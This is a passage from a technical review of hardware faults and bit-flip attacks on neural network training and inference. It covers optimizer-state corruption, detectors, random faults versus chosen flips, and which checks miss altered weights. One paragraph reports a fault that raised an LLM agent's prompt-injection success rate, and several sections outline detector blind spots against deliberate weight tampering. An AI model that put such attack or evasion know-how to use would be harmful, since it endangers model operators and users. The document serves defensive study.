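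In all the delayed and lasting failures, the stored quantity became huge within two steps of the error. Yi He therefore proposed comparing both quantities with limits calculated from the network's properties, and repeating the last two steps whenever a limit is exceeded. For Adam's average of the gradients, the limits were between 21 and 85, while the harmful values were at least 2.7 × 10⁸. The check added at most 0.025% to training time.

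### Why an error in Adam's averages lasts

If m and v are Adam's running averages of a weight's gradients and of their squares, a step with gradient g is, leaving out some details,

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Suppose β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.999, and a weight's gradient has been 1 for many steps. Then m and v are both 1, and each update moves the weight by η.

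Suppose a wrong activation makes the gradient 1.5 for one step. The average m rises to 1.05, v barely changes, and the weight moves by 1.05η. The next step overwrites the activation, and the small error left in m soon fades.

A flipped bit in the stored v is different, because Adam reads v again at every step. If the flip multiplies v by 65,536, the square root is 256 times too large and the weight almost stops moving. Each later step reduces the excess in v by only 0.1%. The table shows the size of the weight's updates, as a multiple of the normal size, if all later gradients are correct:

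| Time since the error | Gradient 1.5 times too large, once | Gradient 1,000 times too large, once | Stored v multiplied by 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 1.05 | 3.2 | 0.004 |
| 10 steps | 1.02 | 1.1 | 0.004 |
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 steps | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The middle column shows that a very wrong gradient also has long-lasting effects. It first pushes the weight too far and then nearly freezes it, because m recovers within about 100 steps but v takes thousands. Averaging v over fewer steps shortens the recovery. With β₂ at 0.95, the weight in the last column would be back to half speed after about 195 steps instead of 10,000.

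A flip in the stored m can cause a larger update than a flip in the gradient. A huge gradient raises v along with m, which limits the update, but a flip in m leaves v unchanged. If the flip multiplies m by 65,536, the next update is about 59,000 times the normal size.

Many injection studies corrupt only calculations, not these stored averages. *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads in HPC Systems* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one exception. It reports more than 300,000 injections, including faults in the optimizer's state. The researchers also built LLMFT, a detector that learns to recognize faults from training signals.

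### What gradient clipping stops

Most large training runs limit the overall size of the gradient. If G contains the gradients for all the weights and its norm ‖G‖ (the square root of the sum of squares) exceeds a threshold τ, the software multiplies every gradient by

$$\frac{\tau}{\lVert G\rVert}$$

Suppose the clipping threshold τ is 1, the gradient norm is normally about 2, and a fault changes one gradient to a million. Clipping then divides every gradient by about a million. The wrong gradient becomes about 1, and the correct ones become so small that the model learns almost nothing from that step.

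Clipping has prevented a far worse outcome, but a gradient of 1 is still very large for a single weight. In a model with 60 million weights and a total norm of 1, a typical gradient is about 0.00013, so the corrupted gradient is nearly 8,000 times too large. Its weight will overshoot and then freeze, much as in the middle column of the table.

In one run without clipping, Altenbernd and colleagues saw a corrupted gradient so large that v became infinite. Any finite m divided by infinity is zero, and 0.999 times infinity is still infinity, so the affected weights could never move again and training stalled completely. With clipping, the same faults caused repeated bumps in the loss, but training continued.

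They also found a flaw in gradient clipping. A single gradient above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ has a square too large for FP32, which makes the norm infinite. The scaling factor is then τ/∞ = 0, so all the finite gradients become zero and Adam updates the weights using only its old averages. In the example with m and v equal to 1, the weight would still move by 0.9η, but the current data would not affect the update. In a cluster, this would discard every replica's work for that step. Losing one step matters little in a long run, but a fault that recurs often could waste many. If a gradient is infinite, multiplying it by zero gives NaN, so clipping does not remove the error.

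Clipping also has no effect on errors that arise after it, such as a wrong calculation in the optimizer or a flipped bit in m or v.

Gradient clipping may also explain why Yi He's limits work less well for language models. Zheng and colleagues found that the limits caught only half of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs. If clipping keeps the gradient norm at or below 1, no single gradient value can exceed 1, and neither can its running average. A limit of 21 would then never trigger unless the error arose after clipping. The limit on moving variance usually doesn't help either, because most language models use kinds of normalization that don't store a moving variance.

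### Which bits matter, and in which pass

Altenbernd and colleagues trained LLaMA-architecture models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters in BF16 on a single GPU. Their tool flips a bit in an input to a matrix-multiply instruction and restores it immediately afterwards. This corrupts the result of the calculation but leaves the stored input correct, as a defective arithmetic unit would.

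They first trained the smallest model for 1,000 steps at a time and injected faults in about one step in ten. Only the upper exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss:

| Flipped bit | Factor by which the input grows or shrinks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or mantissa | At most 2, or a change of sign | None measurable |
| Three lowest exponent bits | 2, 4 or 16 | None measurable |
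| Next two exponent bits | 256 or 65,536 | Higher loss |
| Top three exponent bits | 4 × 10⁹ or more | NaN |

The researchers then injected faults into one multiplication program at a time. The model used five such programs in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Flipping the top exponent bit caused NaNs in almost all of these programs, but the loss rose almost only after faults in the backward pass. The gradient norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some of these runs and to infinity in a few.

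Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes in the loss. One forward program, which apparently calculates attention scores, produced scores as high as 3 × 10²⁰. These scores normally change smoothly from step to step, so the researchers regard a sudden jump as a strong sign of corruption. A jump in the loss or the gradient norm is weaker evidence.

In every run, the weights ended up different from those of the fault-free run, even when the loss was normal. Moving the fault to another part of the GPU made little difference.

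The frequency of the faults mattered much more. For one of the most harmful combinations of bit and program, the results after 1,000 steps were:

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Tyagi and colleagues found no effect at error rates up to 1%, whereas here a 1% rate raised the loss slightly. But their faulty GPU was one of 16, so averaging reduced its errors, and they did not select the most harmful faults.

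The learning rate rose throughout these 1,000 steps, so the sensitivity map covers only the warm-up. Amazon's experiments suggest that the same faults might do less harm later in a run.

### Detecting a harmful update and repeating the step

Altenbernd and colleagues noticed that harmful faults made Adam's updates suddenly larger, shortly before the loss began to rise. Their detector measures the typical size of the updates in each group of weights and takes the largest result, R. It raises an alarm if R changes too much from one step to the next:

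$$\Delta R > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G}}$$

Here μ is the average change in R during the warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and α sets the sensitivity. With α at 0.05, R has to change by 20 times μ to trigger an alarm if the gradient norm rises by 1, but only by twice μ if it rises by 100. An infinite or NaN gradient norm always triggers an alarm.

If the gradient norm falls or stays the same, ΔG is zero and the threshold becomes infinite. The detector could therefore miss a flipped bit in the stored m, even one that made an update thousands of times too large.

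After an alarm, the system repeats the latest step. To test this, the researchers trained all three models for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. They targeted the two most sensitive backward programs and chose bits that do a lot of damage without usually causing NaNs.

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and repeated steps | Added time per step |
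|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

Repeating the steps removed all the measurable damage, and the detector raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But the researchers switched the fault off during each repeat, whereas on a defective chip the error could occur again.

Without the detector, the damaged models fell about 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. The detector adds 0.6% overhead, so it saves time if such faults occur more often than about once every 6,000 steps. Google confirmed corruption in about one step in 6,700 while training Gemini 2.5. Such a detector would roughly break even there if each corruption did as much harm as the injected faults. However, the researchers chose those faults for their severity, and there were no other replicas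 to dilute their effect.

### Faults that fade and faults that persist

*TrainSDC*, a study from Zhejiang University and Huawei, separates temporary from lasting harm with two measurements. If L is the loss at each step and T is the last step, they are

$$D_{\max}=\max_t\big(L_{\text{fault}}(t)-L_{\text{clean}}(t)\big),\qquad D_{\text{final}}=L_{\text{fault}}(T)-L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

A fault that briefly raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 but leaves no difference at the end has a D_max of 0.5 and a D_final of 0. The researchers compared both numbers with the largest differences they saw between fault-free runs.

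They corrupted the outputs of different parts of a layer in two models with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. In the forward pass, the faults that raised the loss most at first were not the ones that left the largest difference at the end.

This is partly because of how attention works. The model compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to get scores, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights for averaging the tokens' values.

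Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are 3, 5 and 4, the output is about 3.6. If a corrupted key makes the third score very large, that token gets all the weight and the output is 4. The model has attended to the wrong token, but an output of 4 looks normal. If the fault instead multiplies the second value by 65,536, the output is about 80,000, which is easy to notice.

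Faults in queries and keys changed the loss only modestly at first but left the largest differences at the end of the run. Faults in the values or the feed-forward blocks caused larger jumps that mostly faded. Gradient clipping may contribute to this, although the experiments did not test it. A huge error can produce a huge gradient, which clipping shrinks along with the rest of that step's update. Attention to the wrong token can produce a gradient of normal size, which clipping leaves unchanged.

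"Lasting" here means only until the end of a run of about 800 to 950 steps. Faults occurred in 1% of those steps, so the last one may have come fairly close to the end. The pattern still held for one model when the researchers changed the layer, the fault rate and the number of corrupted values.

In the backward pass, the location made much less difference. The size of the gradients mattered more, because it determines whether a flipped exponent bit makes them larger or smaller. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, has the BF16 exponent field 01101011. The fifth bit from the right is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536, to about 0.06.

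### Different protection for the two passes

The study's protection system, also called TrainSDC, uses this fact in the backward pass. It applies loss scaling, as in FP16 training, to keep all gradients 2¹⁵ times larger until just before clipping. The gradient of 2⁻²⁰ becomes 2⁻⁵, with the exponent field 01111010. The fifth bit is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller instead of larger. The model loses one gradient, which usually does little harm.

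The scaling does not help with the top exponent bit, which is 0 in any number smaller than 2. The best scaling factor also depends on the gradients. In saved checkpoints of another model, 2¹⁵ was suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, and 2¹³ was better after that.

In the forward pass, TrainSDC computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. To catch other faults, it measures how much each of a few selected layers changes the overall size of the activations, and compares this across data-parallel replicas. If the fingerprints don't match, or if one replica differs too much from the others, TrainSDC discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

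The researchers tested several methods on models with the designs of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, training on six GPUs. Each run had 813 faults in 814 steps, divided between the two passes. The results for the Llama model were:

| Method | Rise in perplexity, 10 wrong values per fault | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 wrong values per fault | Added time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.04 | Training diverged | |
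| Check for infinity and NaN | 4.04 | 28.6 | About 0% |
| ATTNChecker | 4.07 | 25.4 | 7.7% |
| LLMFT | 3.86 | 22.2 | 13.5% |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 2.49 | 1.25 | 12.1% |
| TrainSDC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.7% |

On the Qwen model, TrainSDC did about as well but added 6.8% to the time per step.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. *ATTNChecker* (2025) protects only attention from infinities, NaNs and nearly infinite values, which can leave a model untrainable until engineers reload a checkpoint. The researchers used LLMFT's learned detector without training it for these models. The detector from Altenbernd and colleagues had an overhead of about 1% or less in its own paper, but it does a roughly fixed amount of work per update, so it may take up a larger share of the time when steps are short.

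When faults are small, most of TrainSDC's benefit also comes from its backward protection. With ten wrong values per fault, gradient scaling alone reduced the rise in the Llama model's perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07, while checking only the queries and keys reduced it to 4.00. Backward faults did nearly all the damage in this test, as they did in the experiments of Altenbernd and colleagues, although faults in queries and keys may be the most persistent in the forward pass. With 100,000 wrong values per fault, no single part of the system gave enough protection.

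The forward checks missed more than half of the faults with ten wrong values. They caught every fault in the queries and keys, but missed many in the attention scores and weights calculated from them. Since the final perplexity was almost normal, the missed faults apparently did little harm within 814 steps.

These tests were harsh because flipping four random bits out of 16 hits the top exponent bit in a quarter of the corrupted values, probably far more often than stuck wires did in the simulations of NVIDIA GPUs. But they were also lenient, because every fault was transient and repeated steps always ran without one. A permanent defect could corrupt both calculations of a query identically, or corrupt the repeated step as well.

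## Random faults compared with deliberately chosen bit flips

Researchers can measure how much an attacker's choice of bits matters by flipping random bits and chosen bits in the same model and comparing the damage.

### Two results from 2019

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) compared random and chosen bit flips on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Eleven chosen flips were enough to ruin a larger classifier with 204 million bits of weights.

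*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) found much more damage from flips that nobody had chosen carefully. In nearly all of the 19 image classifiers studied, 40% to 51% of the weights contained a bit that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth when flipped on its own. For VGG16, one of the larger classifiers, the paper estimated that a single flip in a random position would reduce accuracy that much at least 1.32% of the time. At that rate, 100 random flips would include at least one harmful flip about 73% of the time.

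The number format explains most of the difference. Hong and colleagues' classifiers stored their weights in FP32, where flipping the top exponent bit makes a small weight enormous. Rakin and colleagues used 8-bit integers (INT8), which have no exponent. The software stores each weight w as a whole number q and multiplies it by a scale Δ that the whole layer shares:

$$w = \Delta q,\qquad \Delta = \frac{\text{largest weight in the layer}}{127}$$

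If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the step size Δ is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.02 is stored as the integer q = 5, or 00000101 in binary. The first bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives q = −123 and a weight of −0.48. The new weight is badly wrong, but its magnitude is still no larger than that of the layer's largest weight. A single flip in an 8-bit weight cannot change it by much more than that largest magnitude.

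Both papers contain evidence for this explanation. Rakin and colleagues ruined a floating-point ResNet-18 classifier by flipping the top exponent bit of a single random weight. When Hong and colleagues stored a small classifier's weights at low precision, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 50% to between 1% and 2%. Choosing which bits to flip therefore matters far more for integer weights than for floating-point ones.

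The 1.32% estimate assumes that every bit position is equally likely to flip. This is reasonable for particle strikes on memory but less so for defective arithmetic circuits, because their errors tend to cluster and rarely reach the top exponent bits.

### Random faults in language models

*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of injecting more than 13 million random faults into language models while they answered questions, translated or summarized. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst combination of model and task. Faults in weights did more harm than faults in activations because the model applies a faulty weight to every token, while a faulty activation affects only one token at first.

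The average drop of about 2% combines many faults that had no noticeable effect with a few that ruined the answer. The largest drop, 13.09%, came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics problems after the researchers flipped two random bits in one weight. Two random flips in a 16-bit number include the top exponent bit 2/16 = 12.5% of the time, so this drop is roughly what one would expect if flipping that bit nearly always spoiled the answer and flipping the others rarely did. This explanation is only rough, because another model lost 9.36% under the same conditions.

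When Sun and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B's weights to 4-bit or 8-bit integers, the same kind of fault had almost no effect on the model's scores on four multiple-choice tests.

Huang and colleagues compared one flipped bit, which ECC can correct, with two, which it cannot. They used Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model with FP16 weights. Without faults, its average score on 13 tests was 65.5%. One random flip in a weight lowered this to 64.0%, and two flips in the same weight lowered it to 61.9%.

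Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, studied language models that repeatedly decide what to do and act through software tools. They ran these agents more than 4,300 times with two random bit flips in one weight. On smart-home tasks, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output became 51% longer, mostly because in some runs the model repeated a single token until it reached a limit. Agents sometimes recovered from smaller mistakes, for example by noticing that a faulty tool call had done nothing and trying again.

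Rubey and colleagues also measured prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in text it reads. On average, random faults made almost no difference to the injection success rate for Qwen3.6-27B, which was 32.7% without faults and 32.5% with them. The researchers then repeated the whole test with one random fault that had led to a successful injection. The success rate rose from 31% to 43%, and from 57% to 92% in tasks involving the messaging service Slack. The agent still did its assigned work about as well, completing 58% of its tasks compared with 56% without the fault.

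This fault was accidental, but an attacker might want the same effect, and the agent's task scores would not have revealed the fault. The frequency of such faults is unknown because the researchers selected this one for the failure it caused.

### Chosen flips in language models

*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) provides the most direct comparison for language models. Liu and Chen stored the weights of eight models, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters, as 8-bit integers. They counted a model as broken when its perplexity on Wikipedia text exceeded 100, which is worse than any undamaged model's. Breaking each of the eight models took between two and 18 chosen flips.

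For four of the models, Liu and Chen also flipped 0.03% of all the weight bits at random and repeated this 1,000 times:

| Model | Random flips per trial | Trials that broke the model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% |

Millions of random flips were therefore usually less harmful than 18 chosen ones.

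In a smaller model, OPT-125M, Liu and Chen traced some of the rare random failures to single bits. The weights containing these bits all multiplied the same unusually large activation. In Y = XW, an error ΔW in a weight changes the output by xΔW, where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. The large activation was about 6, while most others were below 0.2 in magnitude, so the same error changed the output at least 30 times as much as it would have with most other activations.

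Their defense spreads large activations over many numbers. It multiplies the activations by a matrix Q and the weights by its transpose. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, the result stays the same apart from rounding:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^{\top}W)$$

For example, with two activations, Q can turn (6, 0) into (4.2, 4.2), so that no single weight multiplies the full 6. With this defense, none of the random trials broke a model, and an attacker needed at least 79 chosen flips on the three smallest models. Random faults and attacks seem to do their worst damage partly through the same weakness, and one defense can reduce the damage from both.

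Other studies have looked at flips one at a time. According to *SBFA* (2025), a single chosen flip can reduce a language model's accuracy to nearly zero, and the attack worked on several models and number formats. Wang, Larson and colleagues (*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, 2026) found that most candidate flips do far less damage. They tested the top 64 candidates from each of five selection methods in each of three models with 8-bit weights. Of these 960 candidates, 747 reduced accuracy by less than 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, only five of 320 did more than that.

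The two results are compatible, since one describes the most damaging flip and the other a range of candidates. They also show that attack results depend on how the attacker selects the bits. Liu and Chen needed 2 to 18 flips, but these counts are upper limits on the number required, because a better selection might have broken the same models with fewer.

Accuracy can also understate the damage. In Llama-2-7B, 61 of one method's 64 candidates raised perplexity above 1,000, but only one cut accuracy by half or more. The undamaged model scored 47.1% on the test. Because each question had four answer options, a model reduced to random guessing would still score 25%, a relative drop of only 47%.

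Some models also depend heavily on a few individual weights, which researchers call super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that setting these weights to zero badly damages the OLMo models. But setting the largest weights to zero did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. These models may lack super weights, or their critical weights may not be the largest.

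Most of these experiments changed the weights in software, but *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated deliberate bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU.

### The odds of hitting a critical bit

Suppose k of a model's N weight bits are critical, meaning that flipping any one of them breaks the model. One random flip hits a critical bit with probability k/N. The probability that n random flips hit at least one is

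$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} \approx 1-e^{-nk/N}$$

This formula also gives a rough estimate of k from Liu and Chen's random trials. They flipped 0.03% of the bits, so n/N is 0.0003. For Qwen2.5-7B, P was 3.4%, which gives

$$k \approx \frac{-\ln(1-0.034)}{0.0003} \approx 115$$

The model has about 52 billion weight bits, so a single random flip would have about a one in 450 million chance of hitting one of these 115 bits. An attacker who knew the position of one of them would need to flip only that bit.

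The estimate assumes that single bits caused the failures, which Liu and Chen established only for some trials on OPT-125M. If several flips had to combine to cause a failure, k is smaller. For Llama-2-7B, the same calculation gives a k of about 3, but with only one failure in 1,000 trials, the true value of k could be as high as 19.

Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.32% for VGG16 is about six million times higher than one in 450 million. The two figures are based on different kinds of model and different definitions of damage, but the gap is so large that the number format probably accounts for much of it. Accidental flips are a greater concern for operators who serve models with floating-point weights than for those who use integer weights.

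The formula does not apply directly to ResNet-18, because the 13 chosen flips broke the network in combination. But the chance that 100 random flips would include at least one of those 13 bits is about one in 72,000, so Rakin and colleagues' random test was very unlikely to reveal the weakness that their chosen flips exposed.

A much larger random test could also miss the one critical bit an attacker needs. If researchers flipped 13 million randomly chosen bits in an 8-bit model, one at a time, and none broke it, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 13 million of its bits are critical. In a model with 52 billion bits, that could still leave about 12,000 critical bits.

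FaR, a defense in Liu and Chen's comparison, rewires vulnerable connections in the model. It had no failures in 4,000 random trials across four models, but when Liu and Chen chose which bits to flip, all eight FaR-protected models broke within 46 flips. Tests with random faults can estimate how often an accident will do harm, but they reveal very little about the worst an attacker could do. Tests with chosen flips are also a poor guide to the risk from accidents. Qwen2.5-7B broke after at most 18 chosen flips, yet it survived 96.6% of the trials with more than 15 million random flips.

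### Four differences between accidents and attacks

On the four questions that decide how far accidents and attacks are comparable, experiments that flip random bits in stored weights fall between the two:

| | Defective chip in training | Random flips in stored weights | Bit-flip attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the error land? | Mostly in activations and gradients, through wrong arithmetic, and occasionally in memory | In stored weights | In stored weights |
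| How many bits change, and which? | Often several bits per number, in many numbers at regular intervals | One or two in a single weight, or a set share of all bits | Between 1 and 18 in the unprotected language models above, wherever they do the most damage |
| Does the error persist? | The wrong value usually lasts less than a step, but the defect remains and strikes again | Until the researchers restore the weight | Until someone reloads or corrects the weights, although the chip may be healthy |
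| Did anyone choose it? | No | No | Yes |

Random bit flips in stored weights are similar to an attack in location and duration, so the difference in damage comes mainly from which bits are flipped. Experiments with these random flips are a poor guide to how a defective chip affects a training run, because such a chip rarely changes a stored weight directly.

How long a wrong weight lasts also depends on whether the model is still training. During training, the optimizer can gradually correct it if the wrong value raises the loss. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight typically moves by at most about 0.0003 per step, so correcting an error of 0.5 would take at least about 1,700 steps. In a finished model, nothing corrects the weight, and every answer uses it.

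### Which detectors would notice altered weights

Most detectors for accidental corruption check whether a chip calculated correctly. They can miss an attack on the stored weights, because the chip still calculates correctly with the altered weights.

The checksum test that ByteDance uses illustrates the problem. It compares the row sums of XW with a prediction based on the row sums of W. Take

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

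and suppose an attacker changes the stored 8 to 12. The rows of the product now add up to 49 and 109. The rows of the altered W add up to 11 and 19, and multiplying X by these sums also gives 49 and 109. The test passes. In general, if W′ is the altered matrix and **1** is a column of ones,

$$(XW')\mathbf{1} = X(W'\mathbf{1})$$

holds for any W′. The test would fail, and so reveal the change, only if the software had saved the original row sums, 11 and 15, beforehand. These predict 41 and 93.

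Huang and colleagues describe a version for inference that adds up columns instead, but it also uses the same weight matrix on both sides. *ReaLM* (2025), another checksum-based detector, assumes that the chip reads its data correctly from memory and leaves memory errors to ECC. That is reasonable for accidental faults, but *GPUThor* (2026) shows that ECC does not fully protect GPU memory against deliberate flips.

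Repeating a calculation also fails to detect an altered weight if both calculations use it. Repetition can detect a change that happens between the two calculations. ByteDance's AEGIS detected a stored bit that flipped between the forward and backward passes this way. If the bit had flipped before the forward pass, the two results would have matched.

The following assessments come from this algebra and from how the checks work, not from experiments with attacks:

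| Check | Would it notice an altered stored weight? |
|---|---|
| Checksum test on a matrix product | No, unless it uses sums saved before the change |
| Repeating a calculation with the same stored weights | Only if the weight changed between the two calculations |
| Hardware tests with known answers | No, because they don't use the model's weights |
| Monitoring the loss and looking for NaNs | Only if the damage is large enough to see |
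| Comparing weights between data-parallel replicas | Yes, if the run keeps duplicate copies and they differ |
| Comparing weights with a hash stored earlier | Yes, if the attacker cannot also change the hash |

Adept's comparison of weights between replicas would therefore catch some attacks as well as accidental faults. It would probably still work many steps after the change, because all replicas apply the same averaged update, so a weight that differs in one of them stays different. But if someone alters a checkpoint and every replica loads it, the comparison would find no difference.

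A stored hash is most useful for a finished model or a saved checkpoint, whose weights should never change. During training, the weights change at every step, so the software would have to calculate a new hash after each update and check it before the next one. If the update itself were faulty, the new hash would be calculated from the faulty weights, and the check would not detect the error.

Liu and Chen tested RADAR, which detects altered weights but does not restore them. It stores a short signature for each group of 512 weights and disables any group whose signature no longer matches. RADAR gave several models better protection against the first deliberately chosen flips, but all eight still broke within 100 flips. It also broke every model in every random trial. With 0.03% of the bits flipped, about 71% of the groups would contain at least one flip, and disabling large parts of a model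 does more harm than the flips themselves. Reloading the weights from a clean copy would avoid this damage.

### Whether a recurring error points to an accident

When errors keep returning on one device, as in all 18 incidents that AEGIS found, engineers usually suspect a defect. Recurrence is good evidence against a one-off particle strike but much weaker evidence against an attack. Hong and colleagues describe deliberate memory flips as persistent and repeatable, so an attack could also cause recurring errors on the same machine.

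Bayes' rule shows how much recurrence, R, should change the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{defect}\mid R)}{P(\text{attack}\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid \text{defect})}{P(R\mid \text{attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{defect})}{P(\text{attack})}$$

Nobody has measured how often defects and attacks cause repeated errors. If 90% of defects and 60% of attacks did, a repeated error would multiply the odds of a defect rather than an attack by only 1.5. The starting odds matter more. Large fleets regularly contain defective chips, whereas the attacks described here were all research experiments, so a defect is the more likely explanation even before an error recurs.

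Testing the suspect chip on calculations with known answers is more informative. If the chip also gets unrelated calculations wrong, it is defective. If it passes but the weights no longer match their stored hash, the cause could be a memory error, an earlier miscalculation or an attack. The chip could also still have a defect that appears only under certain conditions.

The position of a changed bit can also help indicate whether the flip was deliberate. In a model like the 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B, a random flip would almost never hit a critical bit, so it would look suspicious if the only changed bit were a critical one. But engineers mostly investigate models that have visibly failed, so in a large fleet they could miss many harmless random flips and find only the rare one that broke a model. Before treating the position as a sign of intent, they would need to check the weights of working models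 and count the harmless flips.
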